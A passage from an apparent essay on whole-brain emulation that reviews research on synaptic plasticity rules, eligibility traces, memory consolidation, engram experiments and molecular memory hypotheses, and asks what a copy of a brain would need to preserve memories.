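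Shindou, Shindou and colleagues (2018), in *A silent eligibility trace enables dopamine-dependent synaptic plasticity for reinforcement learning*, found a different timing curve in another part of the striatum. In their slices, pairing alone weakened the synapses by 32%. Dopamine strengthened them if it came two seconds after the pairing, but not at the earlier or later times tested. In Yagishita's experiments, spines grew most when the dopamine overlapped with the pairing. A trace that simply fades would fit Yagishita's result, but Shindou's requires one that builds up first. *Learning From the Past with Cascading Eligibility Traces* (2025) proposes such a trace, which passes through a chain of steps and peaks after a delay. A drawback of a fading trace is that it mixes together everything that happens while the animal waits.

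The cortex seems to use two traces. He, Huertas and colleagues (2015), in *Distinct Eligibility Traces for LTP and LTD in Cortical Synapses*, stimulated two separate inputs to the same cell in slices of mouse visual cortex. One input always fired just before the cell and the other just after it. After 200 pairings, neither had changed. But if a pipette released norepinephrine, a chemical linked to arousal, right after the pairings, the input that had fired first grew stronger. If the pipette released serotonin instead, the input that had fired second grew weaker. Norepinephrine had about half its effect after a delay of 5 seconds and none after 10, while serotonin had no effect after 5. In the notation above, these synapses follow a rule like:

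d*w*/d*t* = *e*<sub>+</sub>*M*<sub>N</sub> − *e*<sub>−</sub>*M*<sub>S</sub>

The two traces fade at different speeds, and each responds to its own modulator. Which modulator works also depends on the brain region. Dopamine could replace norepinephrine in the prefrontal cortex but had no effect in the visual cortex.

In the hippocampus, dopamine can act after a much longer delay. In *Retroactive modulation of spike timing-dependent plasticity by dopamine*, Brzosko, Schultz and Paulsen paired cells in slices so that the receiving cell fired 20 ms before its input arrived, which weakened the connection by 39%. When they added dopamine within a minute of the pairing, the connection strengthened by 69% instead. Dopamine added after ten minutes only cancelled the weakening, and after 30 minutes it had no effect.

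Fuchsberger, Clopath and colleagues (2022), in *Postsynaptic burst reactivation of hippocampal neurons enables associative plasticity*, then found a way to strengthen the connection even after ten minutes. They added dopamine and also made the receiving cell fire bursts of spikes, and the connection ended up 35% stronger than before the pairing. With dopamine alone or bursts alone, it stayed weaker. Their rule therefore has one more factor, *b*, for the bursts (*d* is dopamine and *α* is a constant):

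Δ*w* = *α* *e* *d* *b*

Hippocampal cells fire similar bursts when an animal rests and its brain briefly repeats earlier activity, so a reward could strengthen only the cells that take part in the repetition. But the slices sat in dopamine for minutes, whereas a reward releases it only briefly, so the same wait may not be possible in a living animal.

Experiments in living mice support the cortical version. Hong, Mesik and colleagues (2022) showed mice horizontal and vertical stripes and triggered the release of a modulator after the horizontal ones only (*Norepinephrine potentiates and serotonin depresses visual cortical responses by transforming eligibility traces*). Norepinephrine increased the visual cortex's response to horizontal stripes, serotonin reduced it, and the response to vertical stripes stayed the same. In single neurons, norepinephrine had this effect in awake mice, but serotonin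 reduced responses only under anaesthesia. Hong and colleagues don't know why, but suggest that awake mice may already have high serotonin levels, or that weakening may be harder to trigger in them.

An emulation would therefore have to include the small groups of neurons that release these chemicals and make them fire at the right moment. Dopamine that arrived five seconds late would produce no learning in the striatum. The Shiu model of the fly does not include these signals, although dopamine is central to how flies learn.

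### Why Hebbian growth runs away

Suppose a neuron has one input with firing rate *x*, and itself fires at the rate *y* = *wx*. The plain Hebbian rule then gives:

d*w*/d*t* = *η* *x* *y* = *η* *x*<sup>2</sup> *w*

*w*(*t*) = *w*(0) e<sup>*ηx*²*t*</sup>

The strength grows exponentially. If *ηx*² is 0.01 per second, the strength doubles every 69 seconds and is 400 times its starting value after ten minutes. In a network the problem is worse, because the neurons that receive the extra spikes also fire more and strengthen their own connections.

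The BCM rule prevents this with its sliding threshold. Oja proposed another remedy in 1982:

d*w*/d*t* = *η*(*x* *y* − *w* *y*<sup>2</sup>)

With *x* = 1, growth stops when *w* reaches 1. If the neuron has many inputs, the squares of their strengths eventually sum to 1, so one synapse can then grow only if others shrink. The subtracted term affects every synapse on the neuron, even those whose sending neurons are silent. Changes at these inactive synapses are called heterosynaptic plasticity.

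Neurons also have a slower way to control their activity, called homeostatic plasticity. When experimenters change the chemical conditions around neurons in a dish, their firing rates shift but return to normal within about a day. Neurons do this partly by synaptic scaling, in which a cell multiplies the strengths of all its inputs by the same factor. If the factor is 0.78, strengths of 1, 2 and 4 become 0.78, 1.56 and 3.12. The cell gets less input overall, but the ratios between the strengths, which may hold what it has learned, stay the same.

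Scaling is far too slow to keep Hebbian growth in check. According to *Homeostatic role of heterosynaptic plasticity*, even "rapid" scaling appears only after neurons have been completely silent for four hours. At the rate in the example above, that is enough time for more than 200 doublings. Zenke, Hennequin and Gerstner simulated networks with a realistic version of the triplet rule and found them stable only if the stabilizing mechanism responded to changes in firing within seconds to minutes (*Synaptic Plasticity in Neural Networks Needs Homeostasis with a Fast Rate Detector*, 2013). In a later review, Zenke and Gerstner estimated that such figures could be wrong by a factor of five or ten, but probably not by a hundred (*Hebbian plasticity requires compensatory processes on multiple timescales*, 2017).

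Speeding up scaling would cause a different problem. Some neurons signal that something is present by firing fast for as long as it is there. If scaling quickly returned every neuron to one target rate, it would suppress this signal after a few seconds and could erase what the synapses had learned. Zenke and Gerstner therefore propose two fast processes that act only when a neuron's activity is outside a normal range. One weakens its synapses when activity is too high, and the other strengthens them when activity is too low. Experiments have found fast heterosynaptic weakening that could be the first process, but the strengthening process in their model is hypothetical.

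### Neighbours and inhibition

Neighbouring synapses can help as well as hinder one another. Strengthening one synapse can weaken others nearby, but it can also make it easier to strengthen a neighbour a few micrometres away soon afterwards. Agnes and Vogels (2024), in *Co-dependent excitatory and inhibitory plasticity accounts for quick, stable and long-lasting memories*, combine such effects in one rule for excitatory synapses. In simplified form:

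Δ*w* = (*P* *E* − *Q* *E*<sup>2</sup> − *D* *w*) × e<sup>−(*I*/*I*\*)²</sup>

*E* is the recent excitatory input in the neighbourhood, and *I* is the recent inhibitory input. *P* and *D* depend on the timing of the two neurons' spikes, as in STDP, while *Q* depends only on the receiving neuron. Because *E*² grows faster than *E*, moderate excitation strengthens synapses and strong excitation weakens them, which stops the runaway. (The full rule has an adjustable exponent instead of the square.) The last factor lets inhibition turn plasticity on and off. When *I* is twice the constant *I*\*, the factor is about 0.02, so the synapses hardly change whatever the two neurons do. If inhibition drops briefly, the same synapses can change quickly.

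Inhibitory synapses are plastic too. In one model, when the two neurons an inhibitory synapse connects fire close together in time, the synapse strengthens if local excitation is too large compared with inhibition and weakens if it is too small. This keeps excitation and inhibition in balance. Zenke and Gerstner are cautious about relying on this plasticity as a brake, because in experiments it seems to restore firing rates slowly.

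The mismatch in speed may also be smaller than it looks. *Dendrites help mitigate the plasticity-stability dilemma* notes that models needing a fast brake usually assume that plasticity never stops, whereas the brain regulates it closely. Inglebert's results are consistent with this, since most isolated spike pairs changed nothing at natural calcium levels. If synapses change only now and then, a slower brake might be enough.

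These processes matter more the longer an emulation runs. A model that runs for an hour could probably leave out scaling, but over weeks a small imbalance between the strengthening of synapses and the processes that limit it could silence the network or make it fire uncontrollably. To include scaling, a modeller has to know each neuron's normal firing rate, which may differ from cell to cell.

### Making a change last

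A synapse that has just strengthened can return to its old strength within hours. For the change to last longer, the neuron usually has to make new proteins. Neurons make many of their proteins in the cell body, far from most synapses, which raises the question of how the proteins end up working only at the synapses that need them.

In *Synaptic tagging and long-term potentiation*, Frey and Morris (1997) stimulated two separate sets of fibres that reached the same cells in slices of rat hippocampus. Weak stimulation of one set normally produced long-term potentiation (LTP) that faded within three hours, but it produced lasting LTP if they had already stimulated the other set strongly. This happened even when a drug stopped the cells making new proteins during the weak stimulation, so the weakly stimulated synapses must have used proteins made in response to the strong stimulation. Frey and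 Morris concluded that stimulation leaves a tag at each active synapse, and that a tagged synapse captures proteins that the cell has made for any reason.

Gerstner and colleagues note that this fits the three-factor equations, with the tag as *e* and the signal that triggers protein production as *M*. But the tag lasts about an hour, and the synapse's strength rises straight away instead of waiting for *M*. Models therefore often split the strength into a temporary part, which fades with the tag, and a permanent part. In an invented example, weak stimulation raises a synapse from 1.0 to 1.5, the extra 0.5 fades with a time constant of one hour, and the proteins make permanent whatever is left of it when they arrive. The synapse ends up at 1.18 if they arrive after one hour and at 1.02 if they arrive after three.

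Lasting depression can work in the same way, and a modulator can determine whether it does. In *Serotonin facilitates late-associative plasticity via synaptic tagging/cross-tagging and capture*, researchers stimulated one input to cells in rat hippocampus at low frequency for 15 minutes, then a second input an hour later. The second input's weakening lasted if serotonin had been present while they stimulated the first, but otherwise soon faded. Dopamine probably has a similar role, since Fuchsberger, Stockwell and colleagues found that it makes hippocampal neurons produce more protein (*Dopamine increases protein synthesis in hippocampal neurons enabling dopamine-dependent LTP*).

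So whether a memory lasts can depend on what else happened to the same neurons within an hour or so. The memory of a dull event might last because something exciting followed it. An emulation that handled each synapse separately would miss this effect, because capturing it requires tracking the protein supply in each cell, or perhaps in each branch of its dendrites.

### Sleep and transfer between regions

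Sleep also affects which changes last. In 1994, Wilson and McNaughton found that hippocampal cells that had fired together while a rat explored tended to fire together again while it slept. This replay happens mostly during sharp-wave ripples, which are short bursts of activity in the hippocampus. Girardeau and colleagues (2009) interrupted the ripples in rats during the hour after each training session in a maze. These rats learned the maze more slowly than rats that received the same electrical pulses outside the ripples, which is good evidence that the ripples help with learning.

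According to Tononi and Cirelli's synaptic homeostasis hypothesis, synapses grow on balance while an animal is awake and shrink while it sleeps. In 2017, their group used an electron microscope to measure almost 7,000 synapses in mouse cortex. The average contact area was about 18% smaller after sleep than after waking, though the largest synapses seemed not to change. Because the study compared different animals, it doesn't show how any one synapse changes during sleep, or by what rule.

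The brain regions that a memory depends on also seem to change over time. Kim and Fanselow (1992) damaged the hippocampus of rats that had learned to fear a chamber where they had been shocked. Damage one day after training eliminated the fear, but damage four weeks after training left much of it intact. The usual explanation is that the hippocampus stores a memory quickly and then, partly through replay, trains the cortex to store it too. Some researchers think that detailed memories of personal experiences always need the hippocampus, and that the cortex takes over only their gist.

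If either account is right, an emulation that never slept might learn normally but fail to retain what it learned. A better plasticity rule alone would not fix this. The simulated neurons would also have to produce ripples and replay on their own, which depends on how well the model reproduces a sleeping brain's activity.

### Synapses of equal strength that behave differently

Eligibility traces and tags are both hidden states. Fuchsberger's experiments showed this directly for eligibility traces. In some slices, a drug prevented the pairing from weakening the connections, so afterwards they were about as strong as connections that had never gone through the pairing. Dopamine and bursts then strengthened the paired connections by 31% but did not strengthen the others.

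Theorists have proposed longer-lasting hidden states to explain how a brain can keep old memories while forming new ones. Suppose a synapse is either weak or strong, and each new experience overwrites it with probability *q*. If *q* is 0.5, the synapse records new things readily, but after ten more experiences the chance that it still holds the original record is 0.1%. If *q* is 0.01, that chance is 90%, but only 1% of synapses recorded the original experience.

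Fusi, Drew and Abbott (2005) avoided the choice in *Cascade Models of Synaptically Stored Memories*. In their model, a synapse still has only two strengths, but each strength has several levels that are increasingly hard to leave. In one version, a signal to weaken always flips a strong synapse at level 1, but flips one at level 5 only one time in 16. Repeated signals to strengthen a synapse that is already strong push it to deeper levels. For example, 100 strong synapses at level 1 and 100 at level 5 would look identical in a recording, but after one signal to weaken, all of the first 100 would be weak and about 94 of the second 100 would still be strong.

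Benna and Fusi (2016), in *Computational principles of synaptic memory consolidation*, used variables that change gradually. They compare a synapse to a row of beakers joined by tubes. The level of liquid in the first beaker is the strength *w*. Plasticity adds liquid to this beaker or removes it, and the liquid then flows slowly between the beakers until the levels are equal. For beaker *k* with level *u<sub>k</sub>* and width *C<sub>k</sub>*, joined to the next by a tube of width *g<sub>k</sub>*:

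*C<sub>k</sub>* d*u<sub>k</sub>*/d*t* = *g*<sub>*k*−1</sub>(*u*<sub>*k*−1</sub> − *u<sub>k</sub>*) − *g<sub>k</sub>*(*u<sub>k</sub>* − *u*<sub>*k*+1</sub>)

The later beakers are wider and their tubes narrower, so they respond slowly and preserve a record of the distant past.

Two beakers are enough to show why a copy of the strengths is incomplete. Let the second be four times as wide as the first, and let an unused synapse have a level of 1.0 in both. Synapse P strengthened a minute ago, so its first beaker is at 1.5 and its second is still at 1.0. Synapse Q strengthened again and again over years, and both its beakers are at 1.5. A scan that measures strength gives 1.5 for each. If nothing else happens to P, its levels meet at (1.5 + 4 × 1.0) / 5 = 1.1, while Q stays at 1.5. A modeller who has only the strengths must guess the second level:

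| Synapse | Strength at the scan | Later strength in the brain | Copy that sets every hidden level to 1.0 | Copy that sets each hidden level equal to the strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P (strengthened a minute ago) | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Q (strengthened over years) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.5 |

If the hidden levels are set to 1.0, the copy starts out perfect but then loses its old memories. If they are set equal to the strengths, the copy keeps its old memories but also makes permanent a trivial change that the brain would have forgotten. Both errors can occur even if the copy's plasticity rule is exactly right.

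Experiments have shown hidden states that last from seconds to a few hours. The slower beakers are a theoretical proposal, and the main argument for them is that they let a network of a given size hold far more memories for far longer. If they exist, an emulation would need to store their levels. In Benna and Fusi's standard version, each beaker is twice as wide as the last and each tube half as wide, so each beaker responds four times more slowly than the one before. If the first beaker's response time is one minute, the 13th's is 32 years. Storing 13 beakers per synapse at one byte each would take 13,000 terabytes for 10<sup>15</sup> synapses, more than Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate for an entire human brain at level 4.

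## Are memories stored in the strengths of synapses?

Benna and Fusi's beaker model, like the simpler plasticity rules, describes how a synapse's strength changes and how long the change lasts. Such rules help an emulation remember only if the brain stores memories in synaptic strengths. Most neuroscientists think it mainly does. Experimenters have repeatedly changed what an animal remembers by changing the strengths of its synapses, but it is harder to show that the brain stores memories nowhere else. Some researchers think lasting memories are stored in the wiring, in the excitability of whole neurons or in molecules inside them.

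### Cells that bring back a memory

Neuroscientists call the lasting physical trace of a memory an engram. To look for one, they use genes such as c-fos, which switch on in a neuron soon after it has been very active. *How Does the Sparse Memory "Engram" Neurons Encode the Memory* describes the best-known method. Researchers engineered mice whose neurons produced a light-sensitive channel when active, unless the mice were eating the antibiotic doxycycline. They took the mice off the drug and gave them foot shocks in a box, which labelled the cells that were active during the training in the dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampus. When the researchers later shone blue light on those cells in a different box, the mice froze, as frightened mice do.

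Other groups have instead used light to silence the labelled cells during recall, and the mice showed less fear, according to the review *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward*. Experimenters have also created false memories. They labelled the cells that were active while mice were in a harmless box, then reactivated those cells while shocking the mice somewhere else. The mice afterwards feared the harmless box.

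These experiments show that activating particular cells can evoke a memory, but not where in those cells the memory is stored. The light makes whole neurons fire, along with the cells they connect to. The Transmitter's *What makes memories last* points out that the labelled cells may store the information themselves or merely trigger recall through other cells that store it.

### Switching a fear off and on

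In *Engineering a memory with LTD and LTP*, Nabavi, Fox and colleagues (2014) studied the link between memory and synapses at one set of inputs to the amygdala, a region essential for learned fear. They put a light-sensitive channel into rat neurons that carry sound information there, so that flashes of light could stand in for a tone. They then paired the flashes with a foot shock ten times. The next day, the rats pressed a lever for reward much less often while the light flashed, a standard sign of fear. A higher ratio of AMPA to NMDA current at a synapse is a sign of LTP. In slices from trained rats, the ratio at these synapses was 4.4, compared with 2.1 in rats that had received the light and the shocks at separate times.

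The researchers then gave the same synapses 900 flashes at one per second, which causes LTD. A day later, the rats no longer reacted to the light. Five trains of 100 flashes at 100 per second, which cause LTP, brought the fear back by the following day. When the researchers repeated the cycle in the same 12 rats, the fear disappeared and returned again. A later study in mice, *Synaptic plasticity-dependent competition rule influences memory formation*, used LTD to suppress fear of a tone for up to 14 days without affecting the animals' fear of the place where they had been trained.

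In rats that had never had the light paired with a shock, the LTP treatment produced no fear. Nabavi and colleagues concluded that LTP at these inputs may be necessary for the memory but is not sufficient. The result also suggests that LTD had not erased everything, since the same LTP revived the fear in rats that had learned it. The remaining difference between the two groups may lie in other synapses of the amygdala, in the hidden state of the treated synapses, or outside synapses. Abraham and colleagues raise a similar doubt in their 2019 review, suggesting that the crucial synapses may have been elsewhere and that the weakened input may have failed to reach them.

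Two further experiments narrowed down where memories are stored. In 2015, Hayashi-Takagi and colleagues trained mice to stay on a rotating rod. They designed a protein that collected in recently grown spines in the motor cortex and shrank them under blue light. Shrinking those spines disrupted the skill, while shrinking spines that had grown during a different task did not. In 2018, Abdou and colleagues gave mice two fear memories that shared many cells in the amygdala. Weakening the synapses that served one memory removed it and spared the other. Storage at the level of whole cells could hardly explain this, because the two memories shared so many cells.

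Abraham and colleagues judge the evidence by four tests that other researchers proposed in 2000. Learning should change synapses, blocking the change should prevent learning, and undoing the change should erase the memory. Experiments support all three, though most of the evidence concerns blocking. The fourth test is whether making the same changes in an untrained animal gives it the memory, and almost no one has come close to passing it. An emulation would depend on this, because its makers would set the synaptic strengths in a network that had never had the experiences.

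### A memory that outlived the strengthening

In 2015, Ryan, Tonegawa and colleagues separated a memory from the synaptic strengthening that normally accompanies it. They trained mice to fear a box, labelled the cells in the dentate gyrus that were active during training, and immediately injected half the mice with a drug that stops cells making new proteins. A day later, the labelled cells in untreated mice had stronger synapses and more spines than their neighbours. The labelled cells in the drugged mice had neither, and these mice showed much less fear of the box.

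But when light switched on the labelled cells, both groups froze equally. The drugged mice remained amnesic afterwards when the researchers put them back in the box without the light. Light could still evoke the memory eight days after training. It did not make mice freeze if the researchers had suppressed activity further along the hippocampus during training, so firing these cells is not frightening in itself.

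The researchers also recorded from cells in CA3, the next stage of the hippocampus. Labelled dentate cells were more likely to connect to labelled CA3 cells than to unlabelled ones, and the drug did not change this. The researchers proposed that the pattern of connections among engram cells stores the memory, while synaptic strengths allow ordinary cues to trigger recall.

Abraham and colleagues reply that the experiment measured the loss of strengthening only at the inputs to the dentate gyrus. Other synapses in the circuit may have stayed strong, and the drug may not have blocked all protein production. A new connection could also be a new synapse or a silent one that has gained AMPA receptors, and either would be a synaptic change. The disagreement is mostly about whether synaptic strengths store a memory's content or only control access to it. Both matter for an emulation of a healthy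 person, because a copy with the right wiring but the wrong strengths might, like the drugged mice, have memories it could not retrieve.

Forgotten memories can also be present but inaccessible. In *Immune activation state modulates infant engram expression across development*, researchers labelled engram cells in 17-day-old mice, which normally lose memories formed at that age. When the mice were adults, shining light on those cells made them freeze in fear. *Extinction-restraint intervention eradicates fear memory encoded in BLA engram cells* describes a similar return of fear after extinction training. So if a fear disappears after an experimenter weakens synapses, the behaviour alone doesn't show that the memory is gone.

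### A timer inside one cell

If a tone regularly comes a fixed time before a puff of air to the eye, an animal learns to blink just before the puff. Purkinje cells in the cerebellum control the blink. They normally fire 40 to 80 times a second, which holds the blink back, and after training they pause at the right moment. In the textbook account, LTD at the parallel fibre synapses causes the pause, and the timing comes from the network, in which different parallel fibres are active at different moments after the tone.

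In *Memory trace and timing mechanism localized to cerebellar Purkinje cells* (2014), a group at Lund University in Sweden removed the network's contribution. They disconnected the forebrain in ferrets and stimulated the parallel fibres directly with a steady train of pulses, so the same fibres were active throughout. They replaced the air puff with a signal through the climbing fibre. The Purkinje cells still learned a correctly timed pause, even when a drug blocked the inhibitory neurons that might have produced it.

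Johansson, Jirenhed and colleagues (2018), in *Absence of Parallel Fibre to Purkinje Cell LTD During Eyeblink Conditioning*, then checked whether the synapses had weakened. They measured how often a single pulse in the train made the cell fire, in 12 cells:

| Pulse | Chance of a spike before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| First in the train | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| 100 ms before the expected signal | 0.69 | 0.11 |
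| 150 ms after the expected signal | 0.58 | 0.49 |

Every pulse excited the same fibres. If training had weakened their synapses, the first pulse should have lost effectiveness, but only the pulse during the pause did. With so few cells and standard errors of about 0.1, the test rules out a large weakening but not a small one, though a small one would not explain the fall from 0.69 to 0.11.

Gallistel, Johansson and colleagues (2022), in *Quantitative properties of the creation and activation of a cell-intrinsic duration-encoding engram*, examined individual trials instead of averages. The pause was one unusually long gap between spikes. It began abruptly, a single volley of input was enough to start it, and its start and end both came later in proportion to the trained interval. The cell seems to store a duration that the input triggers.

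Nobody knows what stores the learned timing. According to *Encoding Temporal Features of Skilled Movements*, one hypothesis is that the input starts a predictable chain of chemical reactions in the cell and that training selects a chain of suitable length. A drug that blocks mGlu7, a type of glutamate receptor at the parallel fibre synapses, disrupts the timing, so the synapses could still store it in something other than their strength. The network may also supply the timing in an ordinary animal, which has no electrode driving its parallel fibres in unison. Ricci, Kim and Johansson (2023), in *A computational passage-of-time model of the cerebellar Purkinje cell in eyeblink conditioning*, acknowledge that most models place the timing in the network, though their own places it inside the cell.

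The finding covers one type of cell and one type of learning, and Johansson and colleagues think LTD probably matters for other motor skills. But this is the clearest case in which adjusting *w* does not seem to explain what a neuron has learned.

### Changes in excitability

Learning can also make a whole neuron easier to fire. Bliss and Lømo saw signs of this in their first LTP experiments. In *Early changes in the properties of CA3 engram cells* (2025), Cupolillo, Grosjean and colleagues trained mice once to fear a box and then recorded from the cells that had been active. Three to four hours after training, those cells received more excitatory inputs than their neighbours but were no more excitable. A day after training, the active cells were also more excitable. The researchers used a different label at each time, so some of the apparent change may come from differences in which cells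 were labelled.

Excitability probably can't store much of a memory's content by itself. A human brain has roughly 12,000 synapses for every neuron, and a cell-wide threshold raises or lowers a neuron's response to all its synapses together. Excitability is better suited to determining which cells take part in a memory, and Abraham and colleagues cite evidence that more excitable cells are more likely to do so.

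A modeller still has to get each neuron's excitability right. The Shiu model gives every neuron the same threshold, so it would not reproduce a change in excitability in a real fly. If the excitable state lasts for years in a person, an emulation with standard thresholds would favour the wrong cells when recalling old memories and forming new ones.

### Gallistel's argument about numbers

The psychologist Randy Gallistel, who worked on the Purkinje recordings, thinks they reveal a general problem. Animals remember quantities such as durations, distances and rates. He asks in *The coding question* (Gallistel, 2017) how a brain could write such a number into the conductance of a synapse and read it out again.

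Suppose, for example, that each pairing of a tone and a shock strengthens a synapse by 0.1 × e<sup>−*t*</sup>, where *t* is the delay between them in seconds. Ten pairings with a one-second delay add about 0.37 to the synapse's strength, and so do 27 pairings with a two-second delay. The input a neuron receives through this synapse therefore doesn't reveal how long the delay was or how many pairings there were.

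Gallistel instead looks for something like a computer's memory. In the Brain Inspired podcast episode *BI 126 Randy Gallistel*, he proposes that neurons store numbers in a code inside the cell, perhaps in DNA or RNA. This code would be compact. RNA has four chemical letters, so a sequence of ten can take 4<sup>10</sup> values, about a million.

A standard reply is that one synapse does not have to store the number. If some neurons fire one second after the tone and others fire two seconds after it, the brain can record the delay by strengthening the synapses of whichever group was active when the shock came. This answers the argument in principle, but it does not explain the Purkinje experiments, where the steady stimulation provided no such groups.

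Tomás Ryan raised a different objection in the next episode of Brain Inspired, *BI 127 Tomás Ryan*. Each memory involves only a sparse set of cells, so the brain would need a way to identify which cells contain the right molecule. That information would have to be stored somewhere, and the connections between cells are the obvious place. Abraham and colleagues regard the specificity of LTP as perhaps the strongest argument against storage inside the cell. A neuron's nucleus would have to record which of its thousands of synapses had strengthened, and nobody has explained how it could.

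### Evidence from sea snails

Striking evidence for a molecular store comes from the sea snail *Aplysia*. Bédécarrats, Glanzman and colleagues gave snails a series of electric shocks to the tail over two days, which made them withdraw their siphon for longer when touched. They then injected RNA from the snails' nervous systems into untrained snails. A day later, the untrained snails also withdrew for longer, whereas RNA from unshocked snails had no effect. A drug that stops cells attaching methyl groups to DNA prevented the transfer. These chemical tags help determine which genes are active, and they can be very stable because a cell repairing one strand of its DNA can copy the tags from the other.

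Glanzman also co-wrote the 2019 review with Abraham, which calls the result difficult and perhaps impossible to reconcile with synaptic storage. But the snails had learned something simple. Shocks make an *Aplysia* more reactive in general, and RNA that made its sensory neurons more excitable could do the same without carrying a record of any particular event. In cultured neurons, the RNA raised the excitability of sensory neurons, while its average effect on synaptic strength was not significant. Claims from the 1960s of memory transfer in flatworms and rats failed to replicate.

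Some theorists combine the two kinds of storage. Gershman (2022) proposes in *The molecular memory code and synaptic plasticity* that molecules inside cells store a model of how hidden causes produce what an animal senses, while synapses store what the animal needs to infer those causes. Abraham and colleagues suggest that reflexes and other simple learning may rely on changes to the whole cell, while complex memories need changes at individual synapses.

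### How a memory outlasts its molecules

Most synaptic proteins have half-lives of two to five days, so less than 2% of the original molecules remain after a month, yet people remember things for decades. Dendritic spines also appear and disappear. Estimates of their turnover in the cortex range from 4% a month to 40% in eight days, partly because some methods of imaging a living brain disturb it more than others. In CA1, the average spine lasts one to two weeks. If every spine were equally likely to disappear, between 1% and 12% would survive a month.

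Neural activity also changes while behaviour stays the same. The place cells that represent a location this week may not be the ones that represent it a few weeks later, although the surroundings haven't changed. Neuroscientists call this representational drift. The Transmitter asked eight scientists about the conflict between stable engrams and drift. All accepted that drift is real, but they disagreed about what it is for. Most thought that memories are spread across synapses, cells and circuits.

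One answer to the turnover problem is that the synapses that matter for memory last longer than average. In mice, how well an animal retains a skill correlates strongly with how many of the spines that grew in its motor cortex during training survive.

Another answer is that a synapse can stay strong while its parts change. In 1984, Francis Crick suggested that molecules might work in groups, so that a cell could replace them one at a time without losing the state of the group. Tsokas, Sacktor and colleagues reported a candidate for such a group in 2024. An enzyme called PKMζ helps keep synapses strong, and a protein called KIBRA holds it in place there. Drugs that stopped the two from binding reversed established LTP in slices of mouse hippocampus and erased spatial memories, including some that were a month old, far older than the PKMζ molecules. The drugs did not affect transmission at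 synapses that had not been strengthened.

This result also answers an old objection to the idea that PKMζ maintains memories. In 2013, two groups found that mice born without PKMζ could still learn, and that a drug thought to erase memories by blocking the enzyme also worked on those mice. Sacktor's group argues that related enzymes take over when PKMζ is missing. In the 2024 experiments, the new drugs had no effect on mice without PKMζ, as expected if they act on its binding to KIBRA. The experiments are good evidence that this binding helps memories persist. The idea that KIBRA captures each new PKMζ molecule as an old one breaks down is an inference from them.

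A third possibility is that no particular synapse needs to stay the same. Many different sets of synaptic strengths can make a network give the same output for the same input, so a brain could keep adjusting its synapses as it learns while preserving their combined effect. Abraham and colleagues cite evidence that blocking NMDA receptors' contribution months after learning damages old memories, which suggests that continuing plasticity helps to maintain them.

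An emulation could leave out protein breakdown and the machinery that compensates for it, because numbers stored in a computer don't decay. Drift is harder to leave out. If the brain preserves old memories by readjusting many synapses at once, an emulation that learns under a slightly wrong rule might damage those memories, even though its synaptic strengths were correct at the start.

### What neuroscientists think

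In *What is memory?*, a 2016 review, Poo and colleagues wrote that there was "a clear consensus on where the memory engram is stored", namely in specific groups of synapses. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) tested this claim of consensus with a survey of 312 neuroscientists. The survey invited researchers who had published on engrams and people who had presented work at a computational neuroscience conference. Only 12.1% of the first group and 7.3% of the second responded, and the second group supplied 279 of the 312 responses.

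Of the survey respondents who answered the question, 70.5% agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in connections and synaptic strengths, not of molecular or subcellular details. Only 45.6% said that a perfect static map of a brain, including the states of its molecules, would be enough in principle to recover at least one specific memory, while 32.1% said it would not. When asked what else might be necessary, respondents most often chose a recording of changing neural activity.

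The survey also asked how likely it was that someone could in theory decode at least some long-term memories from a brain preserved under ideal conditions with chemical fixation and cold. The median answer was 41%, but answers clustered around 10% and 75%, with few near the median. The engram researchers gave a median of 30% and the conference group 50%, a difference that could be due to chance.

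The respondents' median estimate for a whole-brain emulation that reproduced the animal's long-term memories was 40% if the modeller had recordings only from other members of the species. It was 62% if the modeller had recordings from the same animal before preservation. The respondents therefore thought that measurements of an individual's living neurons would provide information that structure might not.

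The response rates were low, so the sample may not represent the field, though the invitations mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, not preservation or emulation. Kendziorra works for the European Biostasis Foundation, which has an interest in preserving people. The survey also measured opinion, and expertise in memory made no significant difference to the answers about decoding.

### What each view would require of a copy

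| Where the lasting record is | What an emulator must copy | Likely result of copying only wiring and strengths |
|---|---|---|
| Synaptic strengths | The strength of every synapse, with any hidden state that protects it | Memories intact |
| Connections among engram cells | Which cells connect, including through weak or silent synapses | Memories intact, if the scan detects those synapses |
| Excitability | Each neuron's threshold and ion channels | Recall that favours the wrong cells |
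| Molecules inside cells | The relevant proteins, RNA or DNA tags, and how the cell uses them | Loss of whatever those molecules record |
| Patterns spread across a changing network | All the strengths together, and a rule that preserves what they do | Old memories intact at first, then at risk as the copy learns |

Emulation would need nearly the same scan under either of the first two views, and researchers can test both on preserved tissue. Some have begun to examine engram cells with electron microscopes, and there is a prize for decoding a memory from a static map of a brain. If memories are stored in molecules, the scan would have to record far more, because a wiring map does not show which genes a neuron has silenced or how long a chain of reactions inside it takes.

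Both views could also be right, since different memories may be stored in different ways. Suppose that synaptic strengths store everything except the intervals learned in the cerebellum. A copy made from wiring and strengths would keep the person's knowledge and experiences but lose the timing of some learned reflexes. It could relearn the timing, as animals do in a few to several hundred trials, but only if its Purkinje cells had a rule for storing a duration. None of the standard rules for changing *w* can store a duration.

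## What does a map of a preserved brain reveal about strengths and rules?

An electron microscope shows membranes, vesicles and dark patches of protein, but not voltages or currents. Most neuroscientists in a 2025 survey thought long-term memories are stored mainly in connections and synaptic strengths. If they are right, a modeller who has only preserved tissue to work from must estimate each synapse's strength from its appearance and look for clues to the plasticity rule in the pattern of connections and synapse sizes.

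### From size to strength

The most useful landmark is the postsynaptic density, a dark patch on the receiving membrane that holds the receptors and the proteins that anchor them. A large postsynaptic density usually sits on a spine with a large head, opposite a terminal with many vesicles (packets of neurotransmitter) ready for release. Neuroscientists had long assumed that large synapses are strong, but few had measured both the current and the anatomy of the same connection.

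Holler and colleagues did so in *Structure and function of a neocortical synapse* (2021). They recorded from connected pairs of pyramidal cells in slices of mouse somatosensory cortex, the region that handles touch, and then used an electron microscope to find every contact between the two recorded cells. Strength rose in proportion to size. If *A* is the area of the postsynaptic density, a modeller can write:

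*w* ≈ *k* × *A*

The constant *k* still has to come from recordings, but the formula improves on the Shiu model of the fly, which counts synapses and treats them all as equal. *Translaminar circuits formed by the pyramidal cells in the superficial layers* reports that postsynaptic densities in layer 5 of the cat's visual cortex range from 0.05 to 0.35 square micrometres. Two connections of five synapses each could therefore differ sevenfold in strength, and a model that only counts synapses would give them the same *w*.

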